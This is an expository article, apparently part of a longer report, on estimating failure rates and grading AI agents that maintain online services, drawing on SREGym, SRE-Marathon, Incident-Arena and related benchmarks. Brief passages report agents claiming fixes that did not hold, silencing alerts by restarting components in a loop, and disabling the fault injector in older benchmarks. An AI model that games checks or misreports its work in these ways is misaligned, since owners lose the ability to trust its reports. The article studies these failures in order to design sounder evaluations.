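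Software improves when its developers repair each fault as it appears, but evidence suggests that the improvement is slow. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total test time grew by a factor of nearly 12 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of less than 4. If the failure rate kept falling that slowly, its sum over time would be infinite. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them achieves less.

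Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion from another experiment. Removing six bugs from one program reduced its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet their standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Repairing the server after a failure is too late for a requirement such as "always up", because the first outage has already violated it. The agent would have to improve without failing, for instance by learning from near misses or from trials on a copy of the server.

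No finite record can show that the sum of the failure probabilities is finite. Changing the first thousand probabilities changes the sum by a finite amount, so whether the sum is finite depends only on later episodes. Failure probabilities can also rise as a database grows or the hardware ages. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure probability needs even more testing than a constant one, because testers have to examine the system at each age that matters.

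### Dependence between episodes

All these calculations treat episodes as independent. If failures come in clusters, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Salako and Zhao analyse this with a model that has two parameters, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. In their model, a series of n tests is clean with probability

(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1).

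If λ = x, the episodes are independent, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If x is 1% and λ is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. The agent then has a 36% chance of passing 1,000 episodes in a row, compared with 0.004% if the episodes were independent. An owner who saw such a record and applied the 3/N bound would conclude that the failure probability is at most 0.3%, when it is actually 1%.

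In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails more than one demand in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999. Similarly, if a grader runs a deterministic agent 1,000 times on the same disk image, the 1,000 passes provide no more evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao also study an assessor who thinks that independence is probably right but gives a 5% probability to positive correlation. Under worst-case assumptions, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below the target rises at first, then falls towards zero as the successes accumulate. This happens because the prior gives zero probability to a perfect system, so even a good system with independent results is very unlikely to pass an enormous number of tests. A bad system with perfectly correlated results is much more likely to pass them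 all, and eventually becomes the better explanation of the record.

If the correlation lasted forever, a system that had passed once would keep passing, but the correlation may come from the tests. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are easier than real use and checks that fail to detect errors. In either case, the successes may stop once real use begins. Their preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor has some prior confidence that the software is faultless.

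Independence can also fail between agents. Suppose an owner adds a second agent that repeats each clean-up, and each agent fails 1% of the time. Both will fail together 0.01% of the time only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming this. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two agents built on the same language model may share even more weaknesses.

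Testing can't easily show whether versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference.

### What a learning agent can guarantee

So far the agent's behaviour has been given, and the owner has only had to judge it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave by trying actions and observing the results. Could such an agent learn to keep a server up indefinitely and guarantee that it had done so?

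Yang and colleagues proved that the only learnable LTL requirements are finitary ones, which are always settled within a fixed number of steps. They use a standard definition of learnable, under which the agent must, with high probability, find a policy after a limited number of trials whose chance of meeting the requirement is close to the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the accuracy demanded and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

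Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Each has three states, called g, h and q, and two actions. The agent starts in g and must never reach q:

- In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g.
- In the second environment, the two actions are swapped.
- Once the agent has reached h or q, it stays there.

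For a server, q could be a permanent outage, h a secure configuration, and the actions two maintenance routines, one of which will eventually cause the outage. The best policy is to repeat the right action forever, which avoids q with certainty. An agent that repeats the wrong action is certain to reach q at some point. The argument then continues as follows:

1. Whatever policy the agent adopts, it eventually leaves g. The action that takes it to h in one environment would have taken it to q in the other. The policy's chances of success in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so it can't be close to perfect in both.
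2. Until the agent has seen a move out of g, it has no information about which environment it is in. In at least one of them, its chance of having chosen a good policy is then no better than 50%.
3. The chance of seeing no such move in N trials is at least (1 − p)^N.
4. To keep the probability of a bad policy down to δ in both environments, the agent therefore needs N to be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

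With δ = 5%, this means about 2,300 trials if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of trials is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL requirement that isn't finitary, including "eventually reach h".

The difficulty disappears if the requirement covers only a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent has to avoid q for 30 steps. If p is one in a million, the agent probably won't discover which action is wrong, but even the wrong action has only a 0.003% chance of leading to q within 30 steps. A risk too small to find in a reasonable number of trials is also too small to matter over a short period, though it matters as much as a large risk when the period is unlimited.

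Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms on the three-state example, with values of p from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms needed more trials to find a good policy reliably when p was smaller.

A guarantee is possible if the agent knows more about the environment, for example that no possible transition has a probability below some minimum. Likewise, if the server's owner knew that an agent's failure probability was either zero or at least 0.1%, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence that it was zero after about 3,000 episodes without a failure. But as Strigini and Povyakalo note, one usually can't demonstrate such a minimum, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very unlikely event is impossible.

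The other option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider objectives that give each trace a score instead of true or false. They prove that an objective is learnable if, for every margin of error, there is a number of steps H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within that margin of each other. This condition is not necessary for learnability, but it holds for every objective whose score a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, and the computer can also calculate H.

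G up, treated as a score, does not meet this condition. A trace on which the server is always up scores 1, and a trace that matches it for the first H minutes and then has an outage scores 0, however large H is. If G up were finitary, the two traces would have the same score once H was large enough.

Discounted reward, the usual objective in reinforcement learning, meets the condition. Suppose each minute of uptime earns a reward, and each minute counts for 0.1% less than the one before. If a server that is always up scores 100%, everything after the first 4,603 minutes, or about three days, contributes less than 1%. An agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy for this objective, but a server that goes down for good on the fourth day still scores about 99%.

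The designer can make later minutes count for more by discounting less. If each minute counts for only 0.001% less than the one before, the first 99% of the score covers about 320 days. Yang and colleagues show that the condition also holds for an objective from earlier research that uses discount factors to approximate an LTL formula. As the discounting becomes weaker, the best policy for that objective approaches the best policy for the formula, but H and the number of trials their method needs both grow without limit.

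## Grading bounded episodes of live operations work

Every estimate of an agent's failure probability relies on graded episodes, which require a rule for what counts as a pass. Two 2026 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) provide such rules for agents that keep online services running. SREGym (May) gives the agent one broken system at a time and checks whether it has recovered when the agent reports that it has finished. SRE-Marathon (September) leaves the agent in charge of one system for about 90 minutes while faults keep arriving.

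### One failure at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers 90 problems. Each starts with a working application, such as a hotel booking site, on Kubernetes, which is software that runs the parts of a service across a group of machines. The benchmark then introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port or disk read errors. Some problems combine several faults.

The agent has 30 minutes and makes two submissions:

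1. It submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares this with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes with at least seven favourable answers.
2. It reports that its repair is complete. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using live measurements such as the share of user requests that succeed.

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. The best results were:

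| Measure | Best combination | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% |
| Repair, which they call mitigation | Stratus, an agent built for this work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% |
| Both in the same run | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% |

When the benchmark added brief, unrelated disturbances, Claude Code's rate for both fell to 53.7%. Agents often assumed the first anomaly they found was the cause and stopped looking.

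A correct repair doesn't require a correct diagnosis. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the combination. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else.

### A continuous stream of failures

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, object that real operations work doesn't arrive as separate, labelled incidents. In their main test, about sixty faults arrive over an hour, followed by 30 minutes of observation with no new faults. The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds and lets it work for at most 110 seconds. The agent sees all alerts so far and keeps its own notes between sessions, but nobody tells it when a fault begins.

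The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. New faults arrive four times as fast at the end of the hour as at the start. On average about six are active at once, and the peak is 10 or 11.

For each fault, the benchmark records three results as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- a: the agent linked an alert caused by the fault to a matching incident report.
- b: the agent named the responsible service and the exact setting, piece of code or other artifact at fault.
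- c: the agent repaired the fault while it was still active.

The total also depends on d, which is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation during the run and 0 otherwise. The score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average of (a + ab + abc)/3 over all faults.

The score multiplies each stage's result by the results of the earlier stages, so a diagnosis earns points only if the agent also linked the alerts, and a repair earns points only if both earlier stages succeeded. In an example from Tian and colleagues, an agent faces four faults. It completes all three stages for one, only links the alerts for another, and completes no stages for the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or 33.3. One attempt at a forbidden operation would halve that to 16.7.

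Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. They ran nine of them with two language models each, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, is a fixed script that uses no language model. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per session, got the best score, 41.3 out of 100, with Kimi K2.5. Runbook came second with 33.5.

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so for one of 57 faults in one run and two of 59 in another. Most methods acted, usually on the right service, but chose a remedy that didn't work. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired.

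The scores therefore come mostly from reports. Tian and colleagues' own agent, ORBIT, scored 25.6 with Kimi K2.5 without changing anything in the system. An agent that diagnosed every fault perfectly and repaired none would score 66.7.

Lighter loads make the gap between score and repairs easier to see. Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on five or ten faults:

| Faults per run | Repaired | All three stages completed | Score |
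|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

From the top row to the bottom, the score falls by about a third, while the repair rate falls by a factor of more than 80. The repair rate is the more useful measure for an owner who cares mainly about uptime. The heavier load is only part of the reason for the decline. In the short runs, the faults stayed in place until the end, which gave the agent more time. The short runs also used different fault schedules and session intervals.

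The choice of models limits what these figures show. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for their low cost and acknowledge that neither is the most capable model available. SREGym's tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and eight other models on 20 repair tasks, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. The tasks differ from those in the other two benchmarks, so the results aren't comparable. Nobody has yet reported how the strongest models perform under SRE-Marathon's load.

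### What the end of a run settles

The measures in these benchmarks correspond to different kinds of requirement, and a finite run settles some of them more fully than others:

| Measure | Requirement behind it | What a finished run settles |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The agent names the true cause in time | Whether it did |
| Repair | The service recovers and stays healthy | Whether it stayed healthy up to a cut-off |
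| Forbidden actions | The agent never attempts one | A violation, if there was one |
| User harm | Total harm stays within a limit | The total for that run |

SRE-Marathon forbids the agent from reading a protected secret, deleting the part of the cluster that hosts the benchmark, or editing the benchmark's rules. A log with one such attempt is a bad prefix for the property "the agent never attempts a forbidden operation", so the penalty applies even if a filter blocks the attempt and the agent behaves well afterwards.

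No method attempted any of the three. But each combination of method and model had only three full runs, one per application. By the calculation behind the 3/N bound, three clean runs exclude only failure probabilities above 63% per run, at 95% confidence. They therefore show little more than that the agents did not routinely break the rules.

To measure user harm, Tian and colleagues add up the requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds. If e(t) is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) the share that are too slow and q(t) the number of requests per second, the harm over a run is

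D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt.

Suppose a shop receives 10 requests a second. The affected share rises steadily from 0 to 20% over one minute and falls steadily back to 0 over the next. On average, 10% of requests are affected over the 120 seconds, so D is 120 requests.

D cannot decrease, so a limit on it works like an availability budget, except that failures at busy times count more.

### How long a repair has to last

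Tian and colleagues credit a repair if the check for the fault's symptom "returns to and remains in a healthy state". In temporal logic, this is FG healthy ("always healthy from some point on"), which no finite log can prove or disprove.

The benchmark therefore has to limit how long the requirement applies, and it ends the requirement when it removes the fault. Readings taken after that would not help judge the repair, because the service would probably be healthy whatever the agent had done.

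One of their case studies shows how briefly a service may have to remain healthy after it recovers. In minute 62 of a run, the benchmark switched an online shop's checkout service to a faulty software image. Keep-agent restored the previous version in minute 65, the symptom check recovered by minute 70, and the benchmark removed the fault in minute 72. The "remains healthy" requirement therefore covered only about two minutes. No repair in the main test had to last longer than twelve minutes, because no fault was scheduled to stay longer than that.

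An agent can also apply the right remedy and get no credit because of the cut-off. In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code restored the previous version in minute 52, after three other attempts failed. The benchmark removed the fault in minute 54, before the repair could take effect.

An agent gets no credit if, for example, it restarts a service and the symptom disappears but returns before the cut-off while the fault is still active. For faults whose symptom check never failed, the benchmark verifies that the agent corrected the faulty setting or code. This is better evidence about the future than a few healthy readings, because a corrected setting stays correct until somebody changes it. It resembles the conditions passed from one clean-up episode to the next.

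In SREGym, the agent chooses when the check happens, because its submission triggers it. A single reading at that moment could catch a brief recovery. Clark and colleagues point out this danger for metastable failures, in which a short disturbance starts an overload that then sustains itself. In one of their problems, service requests time out after 50 milliseconds and are retried up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown sets off a flood of retries that keeps everything slow. The checker has to keep taking readings to distinguish recovery from relapse, but Fu and colleagues note that the description of SREGym's check specifies no waiting period.

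After the agent stops, Incident-Arena measures the service under fresh traffic for 180 seconds and also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failed runs and found that in 782 of them the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not last.

In another task, built so that no repair could last, a program outside the agent's reach put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test change to the database that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed the benchmark's own checks.

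Deliberately restarting a service can reveal more than watching it for longer. If a repair exists only in a running program's memory, the service may stay healthy for months and then fail at the next restart. A test restart reveals the problem at once. *InfraBench* (2026) also checks whether repairs last, and reports that agents often got a system working again but left later obligations unresolved.

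### Why "nothing broke" is a weak grade

An agent that does nothing will usually pass a test that puts it in charge of a healthy server for a day and requires only that nothing breaks, though an owner might prefer this test because it is simpler.

Suppose the server needs attention on 2% of days, chosen at random. An idle agent passes 98% of one-day episodes, while a perfect agent passes all of them. It would take 149 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the idle agent fail at least once. Adding rules against harmful actions doesn't help detect the idle agent, since it never deletes a database or restarts the wrong service.

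Existing benchmarks have had this problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. In one such task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but refusing and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged, so both pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed an empty run through τ-bench's scoring program and found that it passed 5 of 115 shop tasks.

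Quiet tasks can even reverse a ranking. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, had agents watch web pages for an event, such as a share price reaching $500. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never comes, and the agent passes by waiting until the end. The results for two models that could pause for a chosen time between checks were:

| Model | Tasks in which the event never comes | Tasks that require action |
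|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 60% |

The much weaker model looks better when judged only on the tasks in which nothing happens. Those tasks are still worth including because they catch false alarms. Without them, an agent could pass many tasks by luck if it announced shortly before the end of every run that the event had occurred. Likewise, an operations test with a fault in every episode can't show whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone.

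### Injecting faults

When a benchmark deliberately breaks the system, an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. The requirement becomes repairing a particular fault by a deadline, which a grader can confirm from a log. Because the benchmark caused the fault, the grader also has its start time and the correct diagnosis.

This works only if the fault persists until somebody repairs it. Fu and colleagues test that on every task by running a do-nothing agent, which must fail, and a scripted correct repair, which must pass. They found no such requirement stated in the 12 other benchmarks they compared, including SREGym.

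Grading also shouldn't pass a fix that silences the alert but leaves the defect in place. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, this way by restarting components in a loop. In ITBench and another older benchmark, AIOpsLab, the agent could also find the program that injects the faults and switch it off. SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the system instead of the alerts.

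Benchmarks also need faults that show up quickly. Tian and colleagues tested each of their handwritten code and configuration faults by comparing the five minutes before the change with the five minutes after it. A fault qualified only if it had a visible effect in that time, such as an average of at least four server errors a minute. Selecting faults this way makes grading practical but excludes those that cause damage only weeks later.

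Injected faults test reactive maintenance, in which the agent restores a condition after a lapse, but not prevention. SRE-Marathon's fault schedule is fixed in advance, so an agent can't avoid a fault by spotting a risky change before it goes live, which might be the most useful thing it could do on a real server.

### Comparing an agent with no agent

SRE-Marathon removes every fault within minutes, so the service eventually recovers even if the agent does nothing. To find out whether an agent helped users, Tian and colleagues also recorded runs with no agent, using the same application and fault schedule. They divided the harm D with the agent by the harm without it. A result of 50% means the agent halved the harm, and a result above 100% means users were worse off than with no agent.

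Seven of the 19 combinations came out above 100%:

| Method | Model | Harm compared with no action |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, which makes one plan per session from retrieved logs and traces | Kimi K2.5 | 150.5% |
| COCA, a diagnosis method | Kimi K2.5 | 132.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Kimi K2.5 | 131.7% |
| OpsMem, a diagnosis method | Kimi K2.5 | 124.3% |
| Runbook | None | 111.0% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 | 103.1% |
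| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.8% |

RAG with Kimi K2.5 located 39.8% of the faults, more than any other combination except Keep-agent with the same model, but it had the worst figure for harm. Runbook had the second-best score and also did worse than no action. The score does not reflect this because it has no term for harm to users, apart from the penalty for forbidden operations.

These percentages are uncertain, however, because each comparison relies on a single no-action recording, a weakness that Tian and colleagues acknowledge. ORBIT took no action with either model, so its runs should have come out at 100%. They came out at 92.8% and 98.6%, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. The results for Claude Code and ReAct are therefore too close to 100% to show that either did harm.

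Even the larger figures are hard to interpret. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 carried out only five actions in three runs, so either those actions did a lot of damage or results vary by chance much more than ORBIT's two figures suggest. OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest figure in the comparison, 77.4%, and made no verified repairs. Several no-action recordings for each schedule would show how much the harm varies when nobody intervenes, and only differences larger than that variation would be evidence about an agent.

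The comparison also understates the benefit of a good repair. On a real server, an unrepaired fault keeps doing harm until somebody deals with it, but in SRE-Marathon the harm stops after a few minutes.

### From these scores to longer operation

Neither benchmark estimates how long an agent could keep a service running, which also depends on how often faults occur and of what kind. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of SREGym's 90 problems. If every incident were an independent random draw from those problems, it would have about a 9% chance of repairing ten in a row. But it repaired 83.3% of the problems that came from older benchmarks and 59.0% of those with new kinds of failure, so its chance of repairing ten in a row would be about 16% with only the older problems and 0.5% with only the new ones.

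Results from SRE-Marathon depend on the fault schedule in the same way. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on three schedules for the same online shop. Tian and colleagues took their mix of faults from one cloud provider's serious incidents in 2020 and 2021. They set the arrival rate to stress agents, not to match a typical hour, so the 2.4% repair rate isn't a forecast for a server that has one fault a week.

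SREGym's applications are also relatively small. The largest has 40 services, while large companies run thousands that depend on one another. Clark and colleagues say a high score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent can safely be given access to a live system.

Long operation also tests things that a 90-minute run barely tests. SRE-Marathon gives an agent about 45 sessions, which is enough to show whether it can use its notes from an hour ago but not whether those notes would still be accurate after a year of changes to the system. The agent's own changes also accumulate. A raised memory limit or a disabled check may do no harm until traffic grows, and the half hour of observation at the end of the run will reveal that harm only if it appears by then.

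## Grading upkeep whose faults appear after the episode

A repair can pass the check at the end of an episode and still lead to an outage later. Suppose a program on the server leaks memory, and an agent responds by doubling the memory available to it. The server is healthy when the episode ends, so the grader passes the repair. Three weeks later, the program has used up the extra memory and the server goes down.

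The disk clean-ups avoided this problem because the owner had a condition, at most 50 GB in use, that kept the server safe until the next episode. Nobody knows such a condition for most software changes, so the grader has to find out what happens after the episode.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured how often coding agents' merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a project has accepted, needed a later fix. Of 4,505 pull requests from five agents, 4.5% needed a fix within 30 days. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so these rates describe older models.

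### Later changes as a test

A benchmark can make some delayed faults appear sooner by giving the agent further work that depends on its earlier work. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 such tasks from the histories of 68 Python projects. Each task has a starting version and a target version of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The agent has up to 20 rounds to make the starting version pass the target version's tests:

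1. One copy of the model, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements.
2. A second copy, the programmer, changes the code to meet them.
3. The benchmark runs the tests. The next round starts from the changed code, including any mistakes in it.

Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting version and c* the target. Chen and colleagues give the code after each round a value a(c). If it passes at least as many tests as the starting version, this value is

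a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / [n(c*) − n(c₀)].

If it passes fewer, they divide by n(c₀) instead, so −1 means that the agent has broken every test that passed at the start. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γ^i a(c_i) / Σ γ^i, for i from 1 to N.

If γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. For example, suppose one agent's values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, while another's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. With γ = 1, both score 0.47. With γ = 2, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.53.

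Chen and colleagues also count regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail. "No regression in any round" is a safety property, so a later repair doesn't undo a violation. Most of the 20 models they tested met this requirement in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, met it in more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds.

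An agent may do poorly in a late round because its earlier code was hard to work with, or because the remaining requirements are harder, since agents tend to meet the easy ones first. To separate these explanations, researchers need to give the same later task to an agent working on somebody else's code.

### Agent and human code under the same follow-on change

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this comparison on 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks:

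1. They removed the bodies of the functions that the task concerns and had an agent write them again.
2. They kept the result only if it passed all the tests of the original functions and did not already solve the follow-on task.
3. The same model then attempted the follow-on task twice, once on the agent's code and once on the human original.

Both versions of the code pass the first episode's tests, so a grader who used only those tests would give them the same grade. The table shows how the success rate on the follow-on task changed, in percentage points, when the model built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the tasks usable for all four models.

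| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, though some of these differences are tiny. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so 6.2 points there corresponds to a single task.

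Better evidence comes from the 454 cases in which the model succeeded on only one version of the code. In 64.3% of them, that was the human code. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance must explain many of these cases, but chance alone would split them about evenly between the two versions.

Changes to input checks and error handling predicted which version would do better, but standard measures of code complexity did not. For example, an agent's function might return a default value where the human's function reports an error. When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. But a language model that examined each failure on agent code traced only about a fifth of them to such a difference, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

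The experiment covers a single follow-on change, made by an agent. Human developers might find different code hard to extend.

### Faults that accumulate

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lengthens the chain to between three and eight steps, called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch, then extends it as new requirements arrive. In one of the 36 problems, it builds a search tool for Python files and later has to add support for other programming languages. If it designed the first version only for Python, it may have to rewrite much of the code.

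The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, met all the new requirements at 28.1% of the 196 checkpoints. When the tests from earlier checkpoints also had to pass, its rate fell to 14.8%. So at nearly half of the checkpoints where it met the new requirements, it failed at least one earlier test. No model completed any problem without failing a test.

The lower rate is more relevant to an owner, who needs the whole program to work. But it can penalise an agent repeatedly for one mistake, because an error at the second checkpoint causes failures at every later checkpoint until the agent repairs it. So the higher rate is fairer for grading a single episode.

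Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human projects. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Rising erosion might be an early warning of later faults, but other complexity measures did not predict outcomes in Patel and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for doubt.

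An agent's notes can deteriorate too. AgingBench, which Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduced, tests agents' memory over 50 to 200 sessions, more than the 45 or so in SRE-Marathon. It puts facts into the agent's conversations and asks about them at intervals. Zhu and colleagues compared ten memory systems and distinguish four causes of decline:

| Cause | Example from the 50-session tests |
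|---|---|
| The system drops details when it rewrites its notes | One that summarises its history had lost 88% of the facts by the end |
| Similar entries crowd out the right one | One that keeps the full history lost 37 percentage points of accuracy on facts it still held |
| Facts change | The same system gave an outdated value for 57% of changed facts |
| Somebody replaces the underlying model | In one system, 64 percentage points fewer of the stored facts survived than without the replacement |

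A grader who reads individual answers can easily miss this decline. The system that keeps the full history increasingly gave values that belonged to another person or project, in answers that looked normal, and it rarely abstained. Such results support the proposal in *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) to evaluate what an agent carries from session to session.

Researchers using AgingBench can identify causes because they control the whole history. To measure the effect of replacing the model at session 30, they compare the run with an otherwise identical one that keeps the old model. To locate a memory failure, they ask the same question again with perfect retrieval from the agent's notes, and then with the original evidence. If perfect retrieval corrects the answer, the information was in the notes and the agent failed to find it. The owner of a live server can rarely rerun its history.

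### How long to wait

A grader on a live system must decide how long to watch for faults before finalising the grade. Researchers in defect prediction, who train programs to recognise risky code changes, face the same problem. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that defects were found between one day and more than 11 years after the change. The median was usually around 90 days or less, and they considered a 90-day wait a good compromise. If the median is 90 days, this wait misses half of the defects that people eventually find.

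A longer wait also makes it harder to tell which episode caused a fault. If an agent works on the server once a day, a fault has seven possible sources under a seven-day wait and 90 under a 90-day wait, not counting changes by anyone else.

Even within 30 days, a simple rule can often blame the wrong pull request. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of the agents' pull requests were followed by a fix that edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether the fix corrected the original change, which left 4.5%. A grader who relied only on shared files would have failed about five times as many pull requests. The 4.5% is a minimum, because the method misses fixes in other files and fixes that took longer than 30 days.

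A fix shows what somebody changed to remove a fault, but not when the fault began. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two tracing methods applied to the same fix led to different commits. The first method stops at the previous revision of the repaired lines, while the second continues further back. The first can therefore lead to somebody who only edited code that was already vulnerable.

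The owner can make faults easier to trace by saving a copy of the system after every episode. If a test reproduces a fault, the owner can run it on the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the first failure, and repeat. For 90 copies, this takes about seven tests.

The first copy that fails the test doesn't always show which episode is to blame. Suppose Monday's episode removes a limit on the size of log files and Thursday's installs a program that writes huge ones. The test first fails on Thursday's copy, although the new program would have been harmless with the limit. The owner needs a rule for such cases, for example that each episode must leave certain safeguards in place.

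### Unfinished observation

At any moment, the grader will have watched some episodes for the full period and others for only part of it. Statisticians call an observation right-censored if it ended before the event of interest occurred. A repair made ten days ago that has caused no fault has survived ten days, but it has not passed a 30-day test or been shown never to cause a fault.

The Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958, uses such incomplete observations without guessing how they will end. Suppose a grader wants to know what share of an agent's patches (small repairs to code) survive 30 days, and has records of ten:

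- One patch fails on day 5.
- Three are still working when the grader last observes them, on day 10.
- One fails on day 12.
- Five are still working on day 30.

The method considers each day on which a patch fails and calculates what share of the patches under observation survived that day. It then multiplies these shares:

| Day | Patches under observation | Failures | Share surviving the day | Estimated survival so far |
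|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 75% |

The estimated 30-day survival is 75%. The three unfinished patches count toward the estimate on day 5, when the grader was still observing them, but not on day 12. One in six of the patches observed beyond day 10 failed. If the three unfinished patches failed at the same rate, an average of 0.5 of them would fail, bringing the total to 2.5 failures out of ten, or 75% survival.

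Two simpler calculations give different answers. If the grader counts the unfinished patches as passes, survival is 8/10, or 80%, which is too optimistic because it assumes none of the three will fail. If the grader drops them, the result is 5/7, or 71%, which ignores the ten days they survived.

Dropping unfinished cases also biases the result if recent patches that have already failed stay in the sample. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this bias by excluding every pull request merged less than 30 days before their data ended, whether or not it had already needed a fix. This removed 2,269 of the agents' 6,774 pull requests, about a third.

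With ten patches, the figures of 71%, 75% and 80% differ by less than the standard error of the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which is about 16 percentage points. A larger sample would reduce the standard error but not the bias from counting unfinished cases as passes.

In real data, unfinished cases can be the majority. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied how long lines of code last in 120 projects. In the main sample, three-quarters of the lines were still present when the data ended. A test of whether lines survive one year would have had to discard 41% of the lines, because the data covered less than a year of their lives.

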